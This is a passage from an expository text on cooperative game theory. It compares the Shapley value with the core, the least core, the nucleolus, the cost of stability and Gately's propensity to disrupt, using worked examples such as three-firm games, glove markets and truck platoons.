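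Axioms can show that a division is fair without explaining how self-interested players might reach it. Faruk Gul published the first bargaining model that leads to the Shapley value in 1989. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, present another, which works as follows:

1. Chance picks one player, each with equal probability, to propose a division.
2. The others respond in turn. If all accept, the proposal takes effect.
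3. If anyone refuses, the same players continue with probability δ, and chance picks a new proposer. Otherwise the proposer drops out with nothing, and the rest bargain over what they can earn without that player.

The calculation is simplest when δ is 0, because a refusal then always removes the proposer. In Game II, suppose A proposes. If B or C refuses, the two of them are left with 50 to divide. Each has an equal chance of proposing next and taking it all, so each expects 25. A therefore offers them 25 each and keeps 70. By the same reasoning, B would offer 35 each to A and C and keep 50, while C would offer 45 each to A and B and keep 30.

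| Proposer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Each player's average payoff is the Shapley value, but the actual payoff depends heavily on who proposes. A higher δ reduces the difference. If δ is 0.9, A gets 52 as proposer and 48.5 or 49.5 otherwise. As δ approaches 1, the payoffs approach the Shapley value whoever proposes. The result assumes that players' strategies don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein later replaced the random choice of proposer with an auction for the right to propose.

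Ju (2012), in *Reject and renegotiate*, objects that most such procedures force a rejected proposer to stand alone. In reality, people who leave a political party may found another and later negotiate with the first. Ju designed three procedures that allow this, and all three still lead to the Shapley value in superadditive games, but other changes matter more. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, modified Gul's model and found that his condition on the game no longer guaranteed an equilibrium that supports the value.

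### Prices that a player can refuse

*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for groups that have to choose one of several options. In its example, two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, have inherited a firm. Suppose selling it is worth 80 to Sophia and 10 to Victoria, while keeping it is worth 20 to Sophia and 50 to Victoria. Selling is better in total, by 90 to 70.

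Under their Price-Accept-and-Choose procedure, Sophia sets a price for each option, and the prices must add up to zero. Victoria can either accept the prices, choose an option and pay Sophia its price, or reject them and choose an option for free. By rejecting, Victoria can keep the firm and get 50, so Sophia has to offer her at least that much. Sophia sets a price of −40 for selling and 40 for keeping. Victoria accepts, chooses to sell and receives 40 from Sophia, which gives her 50 in total. Sophia ends up with 40, the amount she adds to the 50 that Victoria can get without her.

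If Victoria sets the prices instead, Sophia gets 80 and Victoria gets 10. A coin toss to decide who goes first therefore gives Sophia 60 and Victoria 30 on average. These averages are the Shapley value of a game in which Sophia is worth 80 alone, Victoria 50, and the two together 90. The sisters can also reach the same split without chance. Going second is better, so they bid to set the compensation for going first, and in equilibrium the second player pays the first 20.

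With more players, each in turn can reject all the earlier prices before proposing new ones, and the last player chooses the option. Funaki and colleagues prove that the group always chooses an option with the largest total, and that each player gets their marginal contribution to the group of players who come after them. If the order is random, each player's average payoff is therefore their Shapley value.

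The right to reject is essential. In an earlier version without it, when Sophia set the prices, Victoria would get only 30, the average of what the two options are worth to her. A random order in that version leads to a different rule, which gives each player the average of what the options are worth to them plus an equal share of what remains.

The pricing procedure doesn't apply to every cooperative game. It assumes a coalition can choose the option for everyone, so Sophia's worth is 80 and Victoria's is 50 even though no option gives them both amounts. Separate worths can add up to more than the joint worth, whereas in Game II merging always helps. The three firms could use Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, but this one was not designed for their problem.

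### Fair payment and the freedom to leave

These procedures also limit who can leave and when. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, only a rejected proposer drops out, and A and B can't leave C together if they dislike an offer. Bargaining leads to the Shapley value under such rules, but it might not if any group could leave at any time.

The formula does not compare any group's total payment with what that group could earn on its own. It gives an answer for every game, including Game IV, where some pair can do better by leaving however the total is divided. In the parliament with one party of 35 seats and five of 13, four small parties get 8/15 between them, although they have a majority and could take everything. The value sets a standard for what each party deserves for its contribution, but the four may still prefer to govern without the others.

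## When the Shapley value lies in the core

A division can be both fair and stable if the Shapley value lies in the core. It does if the members of each coalition together receive at least as much as they could earn by leaving. In the four three-player games, each player earns nothing alone and receives a positive payment, so only the pairs need checking.

| Game | Shapley value | A and B get / could earn | A and C get / could earn | B and C get / could earn |
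|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (50, 40, 30) | 90 / 70 | 80 / 50 | 70 / 30 |
| II | (50, 40, 30) | 90 / 90 | 80 / 70 | 70 / 50 |
| III | (55, 35, 30) | 90 / 100 | 85 / 90 | 65 / 50 |
| IV | (48⅓, 38⅓, 33⅓) | 86⅔ / 100 | 81⅔ / 90 | 71⅔ / 70 |

In Game I the Shapley value is inside the core, and every coalition gets more than it could earn on its own. In Game II it is on the boundary of the core, because A and B together get exactly what they could earn without C. The only division in the core of Game III is (70, 30, 20). The Shapley value pays A 15 less than that, so A would gain by leaving with either partner. The core of Game IV is empty.

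Games I and II have the same Shapley value even though every pair is worth 20 more in Game II. In Game II, a player who joins second adds 20 more, and a player who joins last adds 20 less. Each player joins second in a third of the orders and last in another third, so the changes cancel out. But the core shrinks when the pairs can earn more. If every pair in Game II were worth just 1 more, the Shapley value would still be (50, 40, 30), but A and B could earn 91 by leaving, more than the 90 it gives them together.

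### A test for three players

Take a pair i and j and a third player k, and suppose that nobody can earn anything alone. The pair stays if k gets no more than k adds by joining them:

φₖ ≤ v(N) − v(ij).

Player k's Shapley value is

φₖ = [v(ik) + v(jk)]/6 + [v(N) − v(ij)]/3.

Substituting this into the inequality and multiplying by 6 gives

v(ik) + v(jk) ≤ 4[v(N) − v(ij)].

The value is in the core if and only if this holds for all three pairs. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, show that only the strongest pair needs checking. With 4v(ij) moved to the left-hand side, the condition requires the sum of all three pairs' worths plus 3v(ij) to be at most 4v(N). The left-hand side is largest for the strongest pair, so if the condition holds for that pair, it holds for all three.

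| Game | Sum of the pairs (240 or less: a core exists) | Sum plus 3 × strongest pair (480 or less: the value is in the core) | Two strongest pairs (120 or less: the game is convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 150 | 360 | 120 |
| II | 210 | 480 | 160 |
| III | 240 | 540 | 190 |
| IV | 260 | 560 | 190 |

The three conditions can require very different worths for the grand coalition. If only that worth changed in Game III, a core would exist from 120 upwards, the value would be in it from 135, and the game would be convex from 190. Dehez and Pacini also give a simple sufficient condition: the value is in the core whenever no pair is worth more than two thirds of the total (80 in these games). This condition is not necessary, because the value is in the core in Game II even though the strongest pair is worth 90.

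If single players can earn something, the same test works after subtracting from each coalition's worth what its members could earn alone.

Dehez and Pacini calculate that, if all possible worths of the pairs are equally likely, the Shapley value is in the core in 64 percent of three-player superadditive games that have a core, while only 30 percent of those games are convex. Convexity is therefore much stricter than necessary for the value to lie in the core. Real groups don't draw their worths at random, so these percentages don't predict how often the value will be in the core in practice.

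### Why convexity is enough

Game I is convex, which means that no player's marginal contribution falls as the coalition they join gets larger. B, for instance, adds 0 alone, 30 to C, 70 to A, and 70 to A and C together. In Game II, B adds 90 to A but only 50 to A and C, so the game is not convex. An equivalent definition is that, for any coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T contains everyone in both.

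Shapley proved in a 1965 memorandum, which he published as an article in 1971, that the value of a convex game is always in its core. The proof starts with a single order of joining and pays each player what they add on arrival:

1. Choose any coalition S, and consider its members in the order in which they arrived.
2. When a member arrived, the earlier members of S were already present, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, the member added at least as much to this group as they would have added to the earlier members of S alone.
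3. If the members of S had arrived without any outsiders, their contributions would have added up to v(S). Their actual payments therefore add up to at least v(S).

Suppose that no coalition can gain by leaving under the payments from any order of joining. Then the payments from every order are in the core, because they give each coalition S at least v(S), the amount it can earn on its own. The average of these payments also gives S at least v(S). The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so it is in the core too.

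In Game I, the order A, B, C gives (0, 70, 50). A and C together get 50, which is what they could earn as a pair, even though A gets nothing. The other orders give (0, 70, 50) again, (70, 0, 50), (90, 0, 30), (50, 70, 0) and (90, 30, 0). These five different divisions are the corners of the core, and the Shapley value is their average with (0, 70, 50) counted twice. In Game II, only the two orders that start with C give a division in the core, (70, 50, 0). The average of all six is still in the core, but this doesn't follow from convexity.

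Tatsuro Ichiishi proved the converse in 1981, that a game is convex if every order of joining leads to a division in the core. To see why, take any S and T and let the players they share arrive first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T. The members of T together receive v(S ∩ T) in the first stage and v(S ∪ T) − v(S) in the last. If the division is in the core, the sum of these amounts is at least v(T), which is the convexity inequality. *A generalization of the Shapley-Ichiishi result* combines the two theorems by stating that a game is convex exactly when its core consists of the order-of-joining payoffs and all their weighted averages.

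Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, cite a 1992 proof that every weighted Shapley value of a convex game is also in the core. The players can therefore choose any weights without giving a coalition a reason to leave. This is not true of Game II. If C has twice the weight of either A or B, C gets 35, and A and B together get 85, when they could earn 90 on their own.

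### Weaker conditions

Inarra and Usategui (1993), in *The Shapley Value and Average Convex Games*, relaxed the requirement that each player's contribution must never fall. A game is average convex if, whenever a coalition S is part of a larger coalition T, the members' contributions satisfy

sum over i in S of [v(S) − v(S without i)] ≤ sum over i in S of [v(T) − v(T without i)].

The Shapley value is still in the core if one member's contribution falls, as long as the others' contributions rise by at least as much. Yves Sprumont had independently reached a similar result in 1990.

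Skoda and Venel give an example of a game that is average convex but not convex. Scaled up so that the three players together earn 120, A and B can earn 90, B and C can earn 60, and A and C can earn nothing. The game is not convex because A adds 90 when joining B but only 60 when joining B and C. B adds 90 when joining A and 120 when joining A and C, which offsets the fall in A's contribution. The Shapley value is (35, 65, 20), and no pair gains by leaving.

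For three players who earn nothing alone, average convexity replaces the 4 in the three-player test with a 2. Game II fails this stricter test, because 70 + 50 is more than 2 × (120 − 90), although its Shapley value is in the core. Average convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Inarra and Usategui found that it holds for some production games with increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output.

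A different relaxation of convexity guarantees that the core is nonempty, but not that it contains the Shapley value. Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games*, call a game 2/3-convex if, among any three different coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the convexity inequality. They prove that at least one order of joining in such a game leads to a division in the core, and they give a quick way to find such an order.

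Consider a design firm, a manufacturer and a systems integrator. The first two can produce something worth 1, but without the integrator, incompatible standards cost them 4, so the pair is worth −3. All three together earn 1, and every other coalition earns 0. If the design firm joins first, the integrator second and the manufacturer last, and each is paid what it adds, the manufacturer gets 1 and the others get 0. This division is in the core. But the Shapley value gives the design firm and the manufacturer −1/6 each and the integrator 4/3, which is outside the core because the first two would each do better alone. The integrator gets so much because it arrives last in a third of the orders and is then credited with turning the other two's loss of 3 into a gain of 1.

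The loss affects the Shapley value only because the pair can't avoid it by doing nothing. If the two firms could stay apart, their coalition would be worth 0 and the value would be ⅓ each, which is in the core. So before attributing an absurd result to the Shapley value, it makes sense to check whether the worths include losses from mergers that nobody would make.

### One left glove and two right gloves

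In a market with two right-glove owners and one left-glove owner, each with one glove, where a pair sells for 1, the only allocation in the core gives 1 to the left-glove owner and 0 to the other two.

The Shapley value gives 1/6 to each right-glove owner and 2/3 to the left-glove owner. The left-glove owner adds 1 unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the orders. A right-glove owner adds 1 only by arriving second, immediately after the left-glove owner, which happens in one order out of six. The left-glove owner and one right-glove owner together get 5/6, but they would get 1 by leaving, so the Shapley value is not in the core.

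The same conflict arises whenever a player becomes unnecessary as the coalition grows. In the core, such a player gets only what they could earn alone, but the Shapley value still rewards them for what they would add to smaller coalitions. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) finds this conflict in online services that save money by having users' computers help distribute files. The value is in the core if there is one provider and costs fall in a suitable way as more users help, but not if there are two or more providers and costs behave similarly.

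In a larger glove market with the same proportions, the conflict becomes smaller. The core always gives each left-glove owner 1, and the Shapley value moves slowly towards it:

| Left gloves | Right gloves | Value for each left-glove owner | Value for each right-glove owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, studied the limiting case in which there are so many players that each is negligible. Under suitable assumptions, the core then contains only one division, which is the value. One assumption is that multiplying the number of every kind of player by some factor multiplies the worth by the same factor, as it does with gloves.

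### Checking the condition from the makeup of a group

A large group has too many coalitions to check one by one, but sometimes knowing how many members there are of each kind is enough to tell whether the Shapley value lies in the core. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) studies trucks that save energy by driving close behind one another. The leader saves almost nothing, so the followers have to pay it for leading. Based on the study's figures, a fuel-powered follower saves €21 on a 300-kilometre trip and an electric follower saves €14.40. An electric truck should lead if there is one, because it gives up the smaller saving.

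A fuel truck adds €21 unless it arrives first. The first electric truck to join a group of fuel trucks also adds €21, because it takes over the lead and lets the old leader follow. Any later electric truck adds €14.40. Averaging over all orders gives a formula that depends only on how many trucks of each kind there are. Bai and colleagues prove that the value is in the core if

(saving of an electric follower) / (saving of a fuel follower) ≥ (fuel trucks) / (all trucks).

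With these savings, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.69. A platoon of two electric trucks and three fuel trucks meets the condition because its fuel share is 0.6. Under the Shapley value, each electric truck receives €13.50 and each fuel truck €16.80. With five fuel trucks, the share rises to 0.71 and the platoon fails the condition. Each electric truck would receive €14.70, but the second one adds only €14.40, so the other six trucks would gain 30 cents by leaving it behind. When there are two or more electric trucks, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because if it fails, the other trucks gain by leaving one electric truck out.

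For platoons that fail, Bai and colleagues consider core divisions in which every follower gives the leader the same percentage of its saving, and choose the percentage that brings the payments closest to the Shapley value. In the seven-truck platoon, the leader gets €14.40, the electric follower €12.66 and each fuel truck €18.47. These payments differ from the Shapley value by about 4 percent on average.

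This solution sacrifices some fairness, since it gives the two identical electric trucks different amounts. A division that pays each electric truck €14.40 and each fuel truck €18.12 is also in the core and is closer to the Shapley value. The family makes the calculation easy but does not contain the fairest stable division. The model also assumes that everyone knows the savings and that all trucks of one kind save the same amount.

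### A stable division with an unstable way of paying it

The proof for convex games uses payments made as each player joins, which in practice would reward waiting. In Game I, the first player to join gets nothing, while the last gets 90 if it is A, 70 if it is B and 50 if it is C.

In convex games, rising contributions make the final division stable, but they also reward players for arriving late. The only convex games Lim found without this problem are additive ones, where each coalition earns exactly what its members would earn separately. If contributions never rise as the coalition grows, nobody gains by waiting, though the Shapley value may be outside the core.

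His remedy is to keep an account for each member of every coalition that might form along the way. The accounts of a coalition's members add up to its worth, and the accounts of the grand coalition are the division the players want to reach. Whenever someone joins, each member is paid the change in their account. For Game I, the accounts could be:

| Members so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
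| One firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 35 | 35 | – |
| A and C | 25 | – | 25 |
| B and C | – | 15 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 50 | 40 | 30 |

If the firms join in the order A, B, C, A gets nothing at first, 35 when B joins and 15 when C joins. If A joins last, it gets 50 at once. A receives the same total either way, so it has no reason to wait.

The pairs' accounts in this table are their Shapley values. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) shows that in a convex game no player's Shapley value is higher in a smaller coalition, so these accounts never require anyone to pay money back. In Game II, however, A and B would have 45 each, and B would have to return 5 when C joined. The firms could avoid this by choosing different accounts, such as 50 for A and 40 for B when those two pair up, and 45 for A and 25 for C when A pairs with C.

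The accounts make players indifferent about when they join, so they have no reason to hurry. Someone who has not committed to joining, or who would rather have money now than later, may still delay the group. The players must also choose a stable division, since the same method could produce (0, 0, 120) in Game I, which A and B would block.

### Which should give way?

One reason to put stability first when the Shapley value is outside the core is that a fair share of the grand coalition's worth is useless if it never forms. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services* calls the Shapley value "unworkable" for this reason when there are several providers. Stability can also be a kind of fairness. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) pays creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content using a relaxed version of the core instead of the Shapley value, so that no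 group of creators is consistently underpaid. In Game III, A and B might likewise feel cheated if they got 90 for staying in a coalition when they could earn 100 without it.

Putting fairness first makes more sense when members can't easily leave, for example because a law or a long contract binds them. The threats to leave that underlie the core then have little force, and it is hard to see why pay should depend on them. The core can also be harsh, as it is to the right-glove owners, who get nothing. That prediction isn't very secure either. If the two right-glove owners agree to sell only together, the left-glove owner needs them as much as they need the left-glove owner, and any split of the 1 between the two sides becomes stable.

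Bai and colleagues want a division that is both stable and fair. They argue that truck owners who feel undervalued may stop taking part even if they have no better offer, so a stable but unfair division may not last. Their rule is to use the Shapley value if it is in the core, and otherwise to look for a core division close to it. This seems sensible when members are free to leave, but how fair the division can be depends on the size of the core. In the truck platoon, adjusting the Shapley value by a few cents is enough to reach the core. In Game III the core contains only one division, so fairness has no influence on the result. In Game IV the rule gives no answer because the core is empty.

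Adding equality as an aim sharpens the conflict. Lim calculates how far a group can move from the Shapley value towards equal shares before some coalition leaves. In Game I the group can reach equal shares, (40, 40, 40). In Game II it can't move at all, because A and B already get exactly what they could earn as a pair. Even the mild compromise (47.5, 40, 32.5) gives them 2.5 less than that.

A group may stay together without a division in the core if leaving is expensive. At the Shapley value of Game III, A and B would gain 10 by leaving together, and A and C would gain 5. A penalty of 10 for any pair that leaves would be enough to keep the three firms together at (55, 35, 30).

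## Measuring how far a coalition is from stable

The core only separates stable divisions from unstable ones, so it can make a coalition look more or less secure than it is. In Game III, (70, 30, 20) is stable, but the core would be empty if any one pair could earn 1 more. In Game I, the core would not be empty even if every pair could earn 20 more. A group whose division is slightly outside the core may also stay together if leaving would cost its members more than they would gain.

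Several measures put a number on the distance from stability. They answer different questions, and they can put the same divisions in opposite orders.

### Excess and the least core

The excess of a coalition S at a division x is what S could earn alone minus what x pays its members:

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

A group has a reason to leave when its excess is positive. At (40, 40, 40) in Game II, A and B have an excess of 90 − 80 = 10, so they would gain 10 by leaving together. A and C would lose 10, because their excess is 70 − 80 = −10.

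The ε-core is the set of divisions of v(N) at which no proper coalition (any coalition except the grand coalition) has an excess above ε. If ε is 0, this is the ordinary core. A positive ε works like an exit fee, because a group that must pay ε to leave gains nothing by leaving if its excess is at most ε. If ε is negative, every proper coalition must receive at least |ε| more than it could earn on its own. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε for which any such division exists, and that ε is the least-core value.

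In Game IV, each player belongs to two pairs, so any division of the 120 pays the three pairs 240 in total. The pairs could earn 100 + 90 + 70 = 260, so their excesses add up to 20 and at least one pair must be short by 6⅔ or more. The division (56⅔, 36⅔, 26⅔) leaves every pair short by exactly 6⅔, so the least-core value is 6⅔. In Game II, the pairs could earn only 210, which is 30 less than any division pays them, so no division can give all three pairs a margin above 10. The division (60, 40, 20) gives each pair a margin of exactly 10, so the least-core value is −10.

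An exit fee of 6⅔ could therefore keep the firms in Game IV together, but only if they choose the right division. At the Shapley value, (48⅓, 38⅓, 33⅓), A and B together get 13⅓ less than they could without C, so the fee would have to be twice as high.

It also matters whether a group pays the fee once or each member pays it. The fee of 2.5 per person that would keep the four workshop members together totals 7.5 for the three who might leave. If each member bears the cost of leaving, it makes sense to divide each coalition's excess by its number of members before comparing coalitions.

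Sign conventions vary between authors. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, define excess as above. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) defines the least-core value as the largest ε for which a division exists, so Game II would score +10 and Game IV −6⅔. Other authors reverse the excess itself by subtracting the worth from the payment. Authors also differ on whether to count the grand coalition, whose excess is always 0. If it counts, the least-core value can't be negative, and Games I, II and III would all score 0.

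Delbianco and Tohmé report a "stability band" for each player, the range of that player's payoffs over the core. (Their players are the input variables of a statistical model, which share the credit for its predictions.) The band shows how much room the players have to negotiate, which the least-core value does not. C's band runs from 0 to 30 in Game II, while in Game III each band is a single number. When the core is empty, Delbianco and Tohmé use the least core instead, and in Game IV the least core is also a single division. A band of zero width can therefore mean that a game is barely stable or that it is unstable, so the band needs to be read together with the least-core value.

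### The nucleolus

The least core may contain many divisions. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, picks one of them by making the worst-off coalition as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Game I shows why a second step can be necessary.

1. C could earn 0 alone, and A and B could earn 70 together. The two coalitions share the whole 120, which is 50 more than they could earn apart, so the smaller of their margins is at most 25. To reach 25, C must get 25, and A and B must get 95 between them.
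2. Among the coalitions whose margins can still change, the worst-off are now A with C, who could earn 50, and B with C, who could earn 30. Their margins are A's payoff minus 25 and B's payoff minus 5, which add up to 65. The smaller margin is largest when both are 32.5, so A gets 57.5 and B gets 37.5.

The nucleolus of Game I is therefore (57.5, 37.5, 25). In Games II and IV the least core is a single division, so the nucleolus is (60, 40, 20) in Game II and (56⅔, 36⅔, 26⅔) in Game IV. The nucleolus always lies in the least core, so it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty.

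Elon Kohlberg found a way to check a proposed nucleolus without repeating the calculation. For any cut-off, the proper coalitions whose excess is at least that high must be balanced in the sense of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, unless there are none. At (60, 40, 20) in Game II, the three pairs have the highest excess, and weights of ½ balance them. Raising the payment to one of those pairs therefore requires lowering the payment to another.

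The nucleolus can change with players' outside opportunities even when the Shapley value does not. If every pair in Game I were worth 10 less, the pairs would earn 60, 40 and 20. These add up to 120, so the dividend of ABC would be 0. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the two solutions coincide in any game whose dividends come only from single players and pairs, so both give (50, 40, 30). Strictly, their result is for a version of the nucleolus that can give a player less than they could earn alone, but this makes no difference here. As the pairs' worths rise to those of Game I and then Game II, the Shapley value stays the same, but C's share under the nucleolus falls from 30 to 25 and then to 20, because A and B can more easily do without C.

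Focusing on the worst-off coalition can lower a player's pay when the whole group earns more, even though no smaller coalition's worth has changed. Suppose A and B can earn 60 together, and so can A, C and D. Adding only C or only D to A and B earns nothing extra, and every other coalition of fewer than four players earns 0.

| Worth of all four | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
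| 132 | 48 | 36 | 24 | 24 |

The worst-off coalitions are C alone, D alone, and A with B, so each of the three gets 4 of the extra 12. The next worst-off are B alone and the group of A, C and D, whose totals the rule raises by 6 each. C and D together have already received 8, so A has to give up 2. Nobody can earn anything without A, who would have good reason to vote against the improvement.

Dividing each excess by the size of the coalition removes the problem, as long as nobody falls below what they could earn alone. If the total rises by 12, the group can give each of the four players 3 more. Every coalition's excess per person then falls by 3, so the order of the complaints stays the same and the method selects the new division. But this version can differ from the usual nucleolus. In Game I it gives (60, 40, 20).

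### The cost of stability

An outsider may be willing to pay to keep the group together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest subsidy to the grand coalition that makes the core non-empty. The players get the money only if they all stay, so the values of the smaller coalitions don't change. The subsidy must cover the difference between v(N) and the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition at least what it could earn on its own.

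In Game IV that total is 130, so the cost of stability is 10. The division that achieves it, (60, 40, 30), gives each firm 3⅓ more than the nucleolus does. For the three taxi passengers, the cost of stability is £2.50.

A subsidy and an exit fee measure different things. Game IV and the four workshop members both need a subsidy of 10, but the largest excess they cannot avoid is 6⅔ in Game IV and 7.5 in the workshop. The gap can be much wider. Bachrach and colleagues prove that with n players the cost of stability is at most n times the least-core value, and their example reaches that limit. In it, every coalition, from a single player to the whole group, can earn 1. With ten players and equal shares of 0.1, the largest excess is 0.9, but the subsidy needed is 9 because each player must receive 1.

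That game is not superadditive, but even in a superadditive game the subsidy can exceed what the players earn together. One example has seven players and seven groups of three, arranged so that any two groups share exactly one member and each player belongs to three groups. A coalition earns 1 if it contains one of the groups and 0 otherwise. Two coalitions with no members in common can't both earn 1, so merging them never loses money. For stability, each group of three must receive at least 1. Adding up these seven requirements counts every player three times, so the total paid must be at least 7/3. The players earn only 1, so they need 4/3 from outside. Bachrach and colleagues show that the subsidy in a superadditive game is at most (√n − 1) × v(N), and that larger games of this design come close to the limit. If the players are interchangeable, the subsidy never has to exceed v(N).

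Before paying, the sponsor should check that the grand coalition is worth keeping. Suppose five people can share one workshop for 340, but will stay only if no group of three pays more than 60 each on average. They can contribute at most 300, so the subsidy would be 40. Splitting into a group of three and a pair would cost 310, and a subsidy of 10 to the pair would keep that arrangement stable. Bachrach and colleagues extend their definition to cases like this, where the sponsor wants to stabilize a particular set of separate groups.

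### The propensity to disrupt

The measures so far compare what a coalition gets with what it could get. In 1974 the economist Dermot Gately, studying how regions might share the gains from planning electricity investment together, also asked what a player's departure would do to everyone else. A player's propensity to disrupt is

(what the others would lose if the player left) / (what the player would lose by leaving).

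At Game II's Shapley value, (50, 40, 30), A would lose 50 by leaving. B and C would lose 20, since together they now get 70 and could earn 50 without A. A's propensity is therefore 20/50 = 0.4. B's is 10/40 = 0.25, and C's is 0 because A and B can earn their current 90 without C.

A player with a high propensity can threaten the others at little cost. If C got only 1 while A and B got 119, C's departure would cost C 1 and the others 29. That division can be in the core, yet C has a strong argument for a better deal. Gately's solution is the division that equalizes the propensities. When single players earn nothing, a player's propensity is

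(what the player adds to all the others) / (what the player gets) − 1,

so equal propensities require payment in proportion to what each player adds by joining last. In Game II these additions are 70, 50 and 30, and the division is (56, 40, 24), where every propensity is 0.25.

R Documentation's *gatelyValue*, a help page for a game-theory package, reproduces the figures from Gately's example. All three players together save 1,530. Players 1 and 2 save 1,170 as a pair, players 1 and 3 save 770, and players 2 and 3 save 210. A player alone saves nothing.

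| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 763.3 | 483.3 | 283.3 |
| Equal propensities | 827.7 | 476.6 | 225.7 |
| Nucleolus | 955 | 395 | 180 |

All three divisions are in the core, so stability alone cannot settle a dispute in which player 1 stands to gain or lose almost 200. At the nucleolus, player 3's propensity is 1 because the other two would lose 180 if player 3 left, the same amount player 3 would lose.

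With three players, Gately's division is in the core whenever the core is not empty. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025) points out that this may not hold with more players, because the calculation uses only the earnings of single players, the whole group, and the whole group minus one player. Suppose four players can earn 120, any three of them can earn 80, and A and B can also earn 80 as a pair. No other coalition earns anything. Each player adds 40 by joining last, so Gately's rule gives everyone 30. A and B together get 60 and would leave to earn 80, even though a stable division exists, such as (40, 40, 20, 20).

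The rule can also fail to single out one division. If any two of three players can take the whole 120, a player who joins last adds nothing, and every propensity is −1 however the players divide the money. *Conditions for the uniqueness of the Gately point for cooperative games* (Staudacher and Anwander, 2019) identifies this as the only kind of case in which the solution is not well defined.

Vaidya and Littlechild, in *The propensity to disrupt and the disruption nucleolus* (1976), extended Gately's ratio from single players to all coalitions and applied the worst-first method of the nucleolus to it. The ratio behaves badly outside the interior of the core. It is infinite for a coalition that would lose nothing by leaving, and negative for a player who gets more than they add. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) interprets such a negative value as "hyper-enthusiasm" for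 the agreement. The ratio can also be positive when both sides would gain by separating, because the two negatives cancel. If two players who could earn 5 each alone split 8 equally, each would gain 1 by separating, and each has a propensity of −1/−1 = 1.

Charnes, Rousseau and Seiford (1977), in *Complements, Mollifiers and the Propensity to Disrupt*, replace the ratio with a difference, the others' loss per person minus the coalition's own loss per person. They test it on the market with one left glove and two right gloves. They consider the core division, (1, 0, 0), unacceptable because it gives the right-glove owners no reason to join. Gately's ratio also leads to (1, 0, 0) if this market is treated as the limit of similar games with larger cores. Equalizing the differences for single players gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9), which gives the right-glove owners slightly more than the Shapley value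 does.

The difference is always defined, but it can reverse the ratio's ranking of the players. At Game II's Shapley value, the difference is −40 for A, −35 for B and −30 for C, so C looks the most likely to disrupt the group and A the least. Equalizing the difference across players gives the division (46⅔, 40, 33⅓), which A and B would block.

### Does an even spread of gains help?

In 1979, Loehman and colleagues proposed an index based on how unevenly the gains from cooperation are spread. A common way to calculate it is to divide the standard deviation of the players' shares of the gains by their mean. A lower number is supposed to mean a more stable coalition, on the grounds that nobody has much less to lose than anyone else.

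The index needs only what players get and what they could earn alone, so it is easy to calculate even when nobody knows what the intermediate coalitions could earn. For the same reason, it can't detect a blocking group. Equal shares of 40 score a perfect 0 in all four games, but they are in the core only in Game I. The index also doesn't reflect the size of the gains. Three firms that gain 1 each get the same score as three that gain 40 each, though a much smaller offer would tempt away the firms that gain 1.

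In Game II the index ranks four divisions in exactly the opposite order to the largest excess:

| Division | Largest excess | Highest propensity to disrupt | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, (40, 40, 40) | 10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley value, (50, 40, 30) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Equal propensities, (56, 40, 24) | −6 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Nucleolus, (60, 40, 20) | −10 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Lower is better in every column, but only the largest excess directly shows whether a division is in the core. Equal shares are not in the core, because A and B would leave. Of the three divisions that are, the nucleolus protects best if a rival might offer a bonus to any group that leaves. It is the worst of the three if one player might hold out for more, because C gets so little that the others would lose half as much as C if C left. Gilles and Mallozzi, in *Gately values of cooperative games*, likewise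 call Gately's solution "fundamentally different" from the nucleolus.

The measures differ again when the aim is to compare one game with another:

| Game | Least-core value | Cost of stability | Propensity when equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| II | −10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| III | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IV | 6⅔ | 10 | −0.17 |

The least-core value ranks the games from Game I, which has a comfortable margin, to Game IV, where a shortfall is unavoidable. The cost of stability is zero for the first three games because none of them needs a subsidy, so it can't rank them. The equalized propensity is highest in Game I, the most stable game, and lowest in Game IV, where no division is stable. Players in Game I would lose a lot if any one of them left, which raises the numerator of Gately's ratio. In Game IV any two players could do better without the third, so the ratio is negative. A high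 propensity is a warning sign when one player's is well above the others', but when everyone's is high, it means that each player is hard to replace.

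## When a breakaway changes what others earn

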